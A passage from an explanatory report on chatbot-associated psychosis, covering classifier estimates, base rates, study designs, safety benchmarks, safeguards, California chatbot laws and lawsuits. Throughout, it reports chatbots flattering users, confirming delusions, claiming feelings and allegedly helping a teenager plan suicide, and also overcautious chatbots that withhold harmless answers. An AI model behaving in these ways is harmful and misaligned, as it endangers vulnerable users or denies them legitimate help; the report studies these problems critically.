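The groups overlap because one person can show more than one sign. OpenAI says the figures are initial estimates that may change considerably as its methods improve.

To produce such figures, a company first defines what it is looking for. OpenAI had outside clinicians review its definitions. An automated classifier then flags messages or conversations that score above a cut-off. The classifier misses people who express themselves indirectly if the cut-off is high, and flags novelists, worried relatives and people who are joking if it is low.

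As with flags for planned attacks, most of these flags could be false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, or 0.05%, false alarms would make up more than two-thirds of the 0.07% flagged. The true figure could also be higher than 0.07% if the classifier missed many people. OpenAI acknowledges it has to tolerate some false positives, but it did not publish an error rate with these estimates.

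Even a perfect classifier would not measure harm caused by ChatGPT. It would count a man who has had schizophrenia for twenty years and mentions his persecutors while asking for help with a letter, and a woman whom ChatGPT persuaded to see a doctor. It would miss anyone who became deluded in conversation but did not express the delusion that week. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because many of the same people may appear week after week.

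In January 2026, Anthropic researchers analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could disempower the user, for instance by distorting their picture of reality or leading them to act against their own values. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. They measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what a person went on to believe or do. This rate per conversation can't be compared directly with OpenAI's rate per user, because one person may have hundreds of conversations.

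The similarity between some of the percentages means little because they are shares of different things. Bergson and colleagues say their 0.013%, a share of patients over more than three years, converges with OpenAI's figures, which include an estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible psychosis or mania.

### How many people would fall ill anyway?

Jongsma and colleagues, who pooled studies from several countries in 2019, estimated that about 26.6 people per 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had fallen ill at that rate, the number of new cases in a year would have been

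800,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 213,000

That is about 4,100 people every week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health. Many of them would have used it in the days before they became ill, and some would have talked to it about their delusions. Journalists could therefore find hundreds of distressing cases that no chatbot had caused.

The estimate is rough. The rate varies widely between places, is higher in young adults than in older people, and is based mostly on cases that reached health services. ChatGPT's users are also not a random sample of the world's population.

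By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised the risk of psychosis by 5%, it would cause more than 10,000 extra cases a year among its users. Spread across the world, those cases would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation in hospital admissions. So the absence of an obvious wave of psychosis doesn't show that chatbots are safe, though it is evidence against a very large effect.

Base rates can't settle what happened in an individual case. They explain why some psychotic people will have used ChatGPT, but not why it told a man in an emergency department that he was expanding. The transcript study of 19 users and the formal model of a flattering bot make it plausible that such replies strengthen false beliefs, but neither shows how many people become ill because of them.

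### Is "AI psychosis" a sound label?

Nielsen and Osler argue that the term "AI psychosis" is too broad. One published definition includes any psychiatric symptom that begins or worsens after intense use of AI, so it would cover a man with an anxiety disorder whose insomnia got worse, even if he had not lost contact with reality. They also note that people commonly apply the label to Sewell Setzer, who by newspaper accounts knew that his chatbot companion was not real.

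Their other main objection is that what a delusion is about doesn't show which illness is causing it. Schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease can each lead a person to believe that the neighbours are spying on him, and they need different treatment. Doctors don't diagnose "neighbour psychosis", and when a delusion is about a chatbot, they still have to find out which illness is causing it. The patients in the case reports had different diagnoses, including bipolar disorder and drug-induced mania.

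Olisaeloka and colleagues keep the term as a provisional description, partly because doctors, researchers and the public already use it. Hudon and Stip also use it to think about how chatbots affect vulnerable people, not to name a new disorder. A shared name helps researchers find scattered case reports and may prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, which apparently nobody did in any depth when the Danish student was in hospital. There is also some evidence of a pattern. The 17 press cases that Morrin and colleagues collected seemed to involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thought typical of schizophrenia, although the 13-year-old girl heard voices.

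Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, prefer the term "AI-induced psychosis" because they consider it more precise about the origin of the symptoms. But they also say that "induced" does not assert a cause, and that existing reports can't reliably separate a primary psychotic illness from strong beliefs that fall short of psychosis. This defence is awkward because most readers will take "induced" to mean "caused". Pierre and colleagues use "AI-associated psychosis", which means only that chatbot use and psychosis occurred together. That term is the safer choice for a case report, which can specify the illness in the diagnosis.

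### Studies that could establish cause

More case reports would help show which patients to study, but they can't supply the missing comparison. Hudon and Stip propose a reporting system for psychiatric harms from AI, modeled on the systems that collect suspected side effects of medicines. It could reveal a sudden cluster of reports after a new model is released, but it couldn't supply the comparison either, because it wouldn't show how many users had no problem or how many people would have fallen ill without the chatbot.

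Chat logs can help establish the order of events because every message is timestamped. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford are studying patients' logs to learn how psychosis and chatbot use are linked. One useful design would compare each patient's chatbot use in the weeks before the first symptoms with their use several months earlier. Since each patient is compared with themselves, differences in genes or upbringing can't explain the result. But if very early symptoms had already increased their use, the comparison would wrongly implicate the chatbot.

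A prospective study would recruit people while they were well, record their chatbot use, sleep and drug use, and track who became ill. Psychosis is so rare that following 100,000 people from the general public for a year would yield only about 27 new cases. Researchers could instead recruit people with mild early symptoms or a strong family history, who are much more likely to become ill. Hudon and Stip suggest testing whether risk rises with hours of use, and whether it rises faster in people who are already vulnerable. A rising risk would suggest that chatbots contribute to psychosis, but it could also appear because people use chatbots more as they become ill.

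Random assignment would deal with that problem. Giving people a more flattering chatbot to see who became psychotic would be indefensible. But doctors could offer help with limiting chatbot use to a randomly chosen group of patients with psychosis, then compare their relapses with those of patients receiving usual care. The hospital team treating the man in Shah and Morrin's report banned ChatGPT, and he improved. He was also sleeping again, taking olanzapine and no longer using drugs, so only a trial could show whether the ban had helped. Such a trial would test whether chatbots worsen an existing illness, but not whether they trigger one in healthy people.

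Chatbot companies are in the best position to study rare effects in the general population, because they already assign different versions to users at random. Suppose a company wanted to know whether a less flattering version reduced the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% a week to 0.063%, a fall of one-tenth. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the number of users needed in each group is

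n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The answer is about 2.1 million people per group, which is beyond any university but less than 1% of ChatGPT's users. The classifier would have to score only what users wrote, since a less flattering chatbot would produce fewer delusional replies whether or not its users were any better. Researchers would also need to check a sample against medical records, with the users' consent, to find out whether fewer flagged messages meant fewer people falling ill.

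## Which safeguards reduce the harm?

Training a model not to confirm delusions is the best-supported safeguard, because newer models have generally done better than GPT-4o in simulated conversations. Break reminders, parental controls and warnings cost less, but there is little evidence yet that they prevent serious harm. Most of the evidence for any safeguard comes from simulations or from the companies that make the chatbots. Olisaeloka and colleagues say researchers still need to test ways of preventing AI psychosis.

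### Training models not to confirm delusions

Developers can reduce flattery with much the same training that produced it. They collect replies to difficult messages, ask clinicians which are good, and train the model to reply more like those. If a man writes that passing cars are sending him messages, a good reply might acknowledge that this sounds frightening, but say that nothing he has described shows the cars have anything to do with him, and urge him to talk to someone he trusts today.

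In October 2025, OpenAI published its own results for an update to GPT-5. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the updated model met the company's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so experts often differ about what a chatbot should say.

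In Anthropic's own tests, Claude responded less reliably in longer conversations. The company reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that clearly indicated a risk of suicide or self-harm. In simulated conversations with several turns, the rate was 86%, up from 56% for Claude Opus 4.1.

Even a very high score for single replies can leave a long conversation unsafe. If each reply has a probability q of being harmful, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n replies is

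1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful and failures are independent, a conversation with 100 replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. Real failures are probably not independent, because a chatbot that has affirmed a delusion tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Harmful replies would then be concentrated in fewer conversations, with many in each. The share of conversations that go wrong is therefore a more useful measure than the share of replies that do.

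### Independent tests

In 2025, Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues published a psychosis benchmark with 16 scripted conversations of 12 messages each. In each conversation, a user becomes more delusional and eventually asks for help with something dangerous. The researchers ran the scripts on eight models and scored each reply from 0 (brings the user back to reality) to 2 (strengthens the delusion). The average score was 0.91. The models suggested help or otherwise stepped in only about a third of the times they should have, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never did. They did worse when the user hinted at a harmful plan than when the user stated it openly.

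Spiral-Bench, which the developer Sam Paech released in August 2025, tests chatbots in 30 unscripted conversations. In each one, a language model plays a trusting, suggestible user for 20 turns, and another model scores the chatbot's replies. A chatbot gains points for disagreeing or calming the conversation, and loses them for flattery, claims of consciousness or support for a delusion. In the first results, GPT-5 scored about 87 out of 100 and DeepSeek's R1 about 22. GPT-5 was also the judge, which may have raised its own score, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

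Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* describes how MIT researchers turned 18 publicly reported cases, in which a chatbot had worsened someone's psychosis, depression, anorexia or another condition, into more than 2,000 simulated scenarios. A researcher with a background in psychology checked a random sample for plausibility. The scenarios cover problems that a test of delusions would miss, such as a chatbot helping someone with anorexia to eat less. But journalists had chosen the original cases, and language models generated both sides of the conversations and sorted them by type of harm. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, presented the work as a first step in the absence of better data.

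Tests with simulated users put no one at risk, but they can't measure harms such as lost sleep or withdrawal from family. Tests that continue real people's chat logs, such as DelusionEval, avoid part of this problem, and they still find replies from recent models that confirm delusions. Newer models are also worse in at least one respect, since those that Nepal and colleagues tested stopped recommending outside help sooner than older ones did.

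### Withdrawing GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the day after Bowen Wan is thought to have died (City News Service). When it announced the withdrawal, the company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Because they had deliberately kept using GPT-4o, they probably included many of the users most attached to it.

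Removing a model protects even people who would never change a setting or read a warning. But it also takes away something they may depend on, as the grief over GPT-4o showed, and some may move to an app with weaker safeguards. Nobody has published a comparison of how GPT-4o's users fared after losing it. OpenAI could have learned a lot by withdrawing the model from a randomly chosen half of them a few weeks before the rest, with support for both groups.

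### Detecting distress

A classifier can scan messages for signs of crisis, and the software may then display a crisis line, alert a parent or pass the conversation to a different model. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it would start sending sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. The company said these models follow safety rules more consistently. Some users who had chosen GPT-4o were angry to find a different model answering them.

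People who are shown a hotline number may not call it. They may have had a bad experience with a hotline or fear that the police will come, and chatbots seldom ask about these concerns. Classifiers also detect only the risks their makers choose. Wan was not suicidal, so a classifier for suicidal thoughts could have missed a conversation about reducing a medicine that was dangerous to stop.

Moore and colleagues suggest filters that flag delusional spirals and clear rules for when to escalate a crisis, but they acknowledge that privacy could be an obstacle (Stanford HAI). People who know that software is assessing their messages may stop mentioning their symptoms, as they may if their messages could be reported to the police.

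### Breaks and endings

In August 2025, ChatGPT began showing users break reminders during long sessions. The reminders have little downside, but users can dismiss them with one tap. The best evidence on breaks comes from the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which two weeks without AI assistants slightly reduced loneliness. That trial used software to block the assistants, so it provides little support for reminders that people can ignore.

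The time of day may matter more than the length of a conversation. Several patients in the case reports had hardly slept, and Olisaeloka and colleagues propose "sleep nudges" as well as break prompts. A firm stop at 2 a.m. would interrupt a sleepless person more reliably than a reminder after three hours of afternoon use, though it would annoy night-shift workers.

Some people want to stop using a chatbot but can't. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* reports on a lawsuit that the parents of a 13-year-old named Emma filed against Google in November 2026. They allege that she exchanged thousands of messages a month with Gemini, many of them on a school laptop, and asked it how to stop her "addiction" to it. They also allege that Gemini helped her plan a suicide, which she did not attempt, and that nobody alerted her parents or the school. Google said its AI search features connect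 people in crisis with real-world support, as its ordinary search has long done.

A chatbot can also end a conversation. Anthropic gave some Claude models this ability in August 2025 for dealing with persistently abusive users, but instructed them not to use it when someone might be at risk of harming themselves or others. Ending a delusional conversation would at least keep the accumulated praise out of the next chat's input. But the user might feel abandoned, or might conclude that the company had silenced a friend they believe is conscious. The chatbot could more gently offer to start a new conversation and explain why.

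### Memory and claims of sentience

Turning off memory should reduce flattery in some chatbots. Jain and colleagues found that some models agreed much more when they had a profile of the user, while others hardly changed. But memory can also protect people. If a woman tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been thinking about suicide and asks on Tuesday how many of her tablets are safe to take, a chatbot without memory will treat the second question as routine. A developer could keep safety information and discard praise and shared stories, but it would then be storing some of the user's most private messages.

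Developers can also train chatbots not to claim feelings, love or a hidden self. In the chat logs, such claims often accompanied delusions and long romantic conversations, though the logs can't show whether removing the claims would have helped. The closest test of this is an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, in which colder chatbots were easier to part with but lifted people's mood slightly less.

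A notice that the chatbot is not human seems to be a much weaker safeguard. Sewell Setzer saw one above every chat and reportedly understood it. A notice may help someone who thinks the chatbot is human, but it can't do much for a person who knows the character is artificial and loves it anyway, especially if the character's next line contradicts the notice.

### Age limits and parental controls

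Character.AI took one of the strictest steps in October 2025, when it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November, with a daily time limit until then. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories and videos. The ban removes the kind of conversation Setzer had, but a determined teenager can lie about his age or use another chatbot. It also takes a harmless hobby away from some teenagers.

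To apply such a rule, a company has to know who is under 18. It can ask for an identity document, estimate age from a selfie, or predict it from how a person uses the service. OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026 and lets adults prove their age if the system gets it wrong. Suppose a service has 1 billion adult users and 100 million under 18, and its system misjudges 2% of the adults and 10% of the minors. It would restrict 20 million adults and leave 10 million minors in the adult version. A stricter setting would catch more minors, but the company would also ask more adults for a photograph or document that thieves might later steal.

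ChatGPT's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's set quiet hours, switch off memory and receive an alert if the system detects a serious risk of self-harm. An alert could have warned the parents in the Raine case, who did not know what their son was telling the chatbot. The controls work only if a parent sets them up and the teenager does not open a second account. An alert could also put a teenager in danger if the parent is causing the distress.

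Measures for minors do not cover most of the people known to have had delusions. The median age in the 185 reports to the Human Line Project was 35, and Wan, Brooks and Soelberg were all adults.

### Warnings

General warnings about flattery are unlikely to do much on their own. Such warnings lowered the risk of a false conviction in simulations by Chandra and colleagues but did not remove it. Most of the students tested by Bo and colleagues did not notice a chatbot's flattery while they were using it.

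A specific warning at the right moment may work better, since people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues responded to expressions of doubt in an answer. When Jonathan Gavalas sent a picture of a number plate, for example, the chatbot could have helped by telling him that it had no way to find out who owned the car.

### When safeguards go too far

A chatbot that treats every unusual idea as a symptom would fail many people. Novelists write about murder, religious people describe hearing from God, and a few amateurs do find new mathematics. Someone who shares a sad poem and gets a hotline number in reply may stop sharing poems. Ash rarely gave direct answers even to RAND's harmless questions about suicide, so it would have been little use to a person looking for statistics or trying to understand a friend's death.

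A chatbot can also keep recommending outside help without checking on the user. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this, rarely asking about the user's safety once the subject changed. A test that looks only for the recommendation would score this behaviour well.

A chatbot can disagree kindly, as a friend does when they say, "I can see how hurt you are, and I think you've misread her message." Training on examples of kind disagreement, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, might make a model warm without making it less accurate. Developers could find out by testing the model on messages from people who need correction and similar messages from people who don't. Both sets are needed because a model that challenged 95% of delusions would be much less impressive if it also challenged 40% of ordinary religious beliefs.

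### What the law requires

California passed one of the first American laws on companion chatbots, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025 (Governor of California (2025)). It requires companies to give notice that the software isn't human and to publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025). The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Companies must also remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours. Emma's parents are suing Google partly under this law. The same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations (KPBS's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*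 (2026)).

On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI publicly supported it, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports. It replaces the duties towards known minors in SB 243 with much broader ones, which National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* sets out. Companies must establish users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. For a child's account, the default settings must:

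- turn off memory between conversations, with some exceptions from age 16
- turn off push notifications
- limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day.

Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also assess risks before releasing a new chatbot and commission independent safety audits (Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*). The main duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, an article by FIRE, a free-speech group that opposes the law.

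Adam's Law also covers what chatbots may say to minors. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, encouraging a child to hide its use, discouraging a child from raising safety concerns with suitable people, or using "excessive praise or flattery". These behaviors closely match what families have alleged in court. The time limits are less well grounded, since no experiment has shown that two hours of use is safe and three hours is not.

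The 42 attorneys general who wrote to developers in December 2025 asked for independent audits and safety tests before release, but their letter wasn't binding. China's rules on human-like chatbot services took effect in July 2026. The December 2025 draft of those rules called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and for a human to take over if a user spoke of suicide.

American states are also using the courts. Kentucky sued Character.AI's owner in early 2026 (Frances and Pierre (2026)). In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in a suit that also names Sam Altman, and it has opened a criminal investigation as well (Rinkerman (2026)). Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix (2026)).

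### Product or speech?

A chatbot is a designed system whose output is words, so courts have to decide whether to treat it more like a product or like speech. Someone injured by a lawnmower with no blade guard can sue the maker for a defective design, but a reader left in despair by a novel generally can't sue the publisher, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech. Companies may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from most claims over content posted by other people, though that defence looks weaker for a chatbot, which generates its own replies.

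The first important ruling came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia's claims of defective design and failure to warn against Character.AI go ahead. The company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but the judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). That article also says the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned particular design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it remained an open question whether the chatbot was a product. The judge decided only that the claims could continue, and a settlement in January 2026 ended the case before the court gave a final answer.

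In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Earlier that month, Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, had told a federal court that the First Amendment can't protect the company's conduct (Capriel (2026), in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too.

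A social media case offers plaintiffs some encouragement. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user, and in June 2026 the judge upheld the verdict because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed her, regardless of the content it showed (Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*). Meta expects to win on appeal. The comparison with chatbots is also imperfect, because an endless feed can keep a child awake whatever it shows, while nobody can tell whether a chatbot is flattering without reading what it wrote.

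FIRE argues that choices about training and filtering are expressive, so the First Amendment should protect the resulting output. This is a serious objection to a ban on "excessive praise", since officials would have to judge how much praise a remark deserved. It is less convincing against a time limit or a duty to alert parents, which don't require anyone to judge an opinion. The states' claims about misleading safety promises may be even easier to defend, because they concern OpenAI's own statements to customers rather than ChatGPT's output.

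Wan's parents also argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to build one for prescriptions. They cite the company's published rules for its models, which, according to IBTimes UK, don't let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text but give less force to the guidance on medical advice. A judge might find this persuasive, though it is easier to recognise a copied song lyric than to separate dangerous medical advice from useful information.

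Even if courts treat chatbots as products, families will have to prove that a defect caused the harm. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg to continue its federal suit alongside the state suit by his mother's estate. The judge noted that whether ChatGPT caused his mother's death and whether it caused his suicide may be different questions (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Some states also limit which injuries people can sue over. A federal court dismissed a gambling addiction suit because New York law requires physical injury for a product liability claim, and a similar rule could defeat claims by people who lost a career or their savings in a delusional spiral.

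A San Francisco court brought together 12 of the lawsuits against OpenAI in early 2026. Five of the eight cases in the original request to coordinate them concerned deaths, including Adam Raine's (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). Lawyers expect newer cases, including Mathias Habib's, to join them (Tech Justice Law (2026)).

The public may soon see more of the evidence. On 3 December 2026, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep ChatGPT's conversations with the Tumbler Ridge attacker sealed. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she allowed the parties to hide only weapon-making instructions and one name, and set 8 December for filing the rest of the complaints publicly. The plaintiffs' lawyers selected the passages that those complaints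 contain.

### What users can do

A person who is unsure about a chatbot's answer should check it outside the conversation, especially before doing something hard to undo, such as stopping a medicine or leaving a job. Asking the same chatbot again is a poor check, as Brooks's case shows.

A second chatbot can help if the person starts a new conversation with memory off and presents the idea as someone else's. "A colleague sent me this theory. What is wrong with it?" is less likely to prompt flattery than "I've made a discovery." The experiments on sycophancy support this advice, since chatbots criticized a text more harshly when users did not claim to like it. Costello and colleagues also showed that a chatbot arguing from evidence can weaken a false belief, though their participants were unsure of the belief rather than deluded.

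Keeping the phone out of the bedroom is sensible because lost sleep comes up repeatedly in the case reports. No trial has tested whether removing the phone prevents a breakdown.

### What relatives can do

Olisaeloka and colleagues list social withdrawal and mood changes as early warning signs for families. The cases suggest others, such as sleepless nights, secrecy about the chatbot, talk of a mission, or a sudden decision to stop treatment. Any of these can have an ordinary cause, so a relative might begin by asking what the person discusses with the chatbot and how they have been sleeping.

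Staying in contact is probably more useful than winning the argument. Someone who already suspects his family may take a lecture, or a confiscated phone, as proof that they are against him. Showing him another person's story may help, as it did for the man who recognised himself in an article about Brooks. This advice is based on anecdotes and general experience with delusions, not trials with chatbot users.

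If a person talks about suicide or violence, or becomes confused after several nights without sleep, relatives should get urgent medical help before considering the chatbot's role. They can save the chat history if it is safe to do so, because the order of events may matter to a doctor.

### What clinicians can do

Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend that clinicians routinely ask about chatbot use when a patient has new psychosis, unstable moods or changed behaviour. Besides the number of hours, a clinician should find out what the patient uses the chatbot for, how much they trust it, whether they think it has a mind, and whether they use it most when sleepless, intoxicated or under stress. If the clinician and patient read some of the conversation together, they may see which beliefs the chatbot has been supporting.

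For treatment, they suggest agreed limits on chatbot use, better sleep, less drug and alcohol use, and more contact with other people. The advice about sleep and drugs applies to psychosis in general, whether or not a chatbot caused it. The evidence for limiting chatbot use is much weaker, mostly case reports in which patients received several treatments at once. Asking patients about their chatbot use takes a few minutes and can reveal a problem that ordinary questions miss. The man in Shah and Morrin's report refused his olanzapine because of what ChatGPT had told him, and a doctor who didn't know that would have had little chance of answering the objection.
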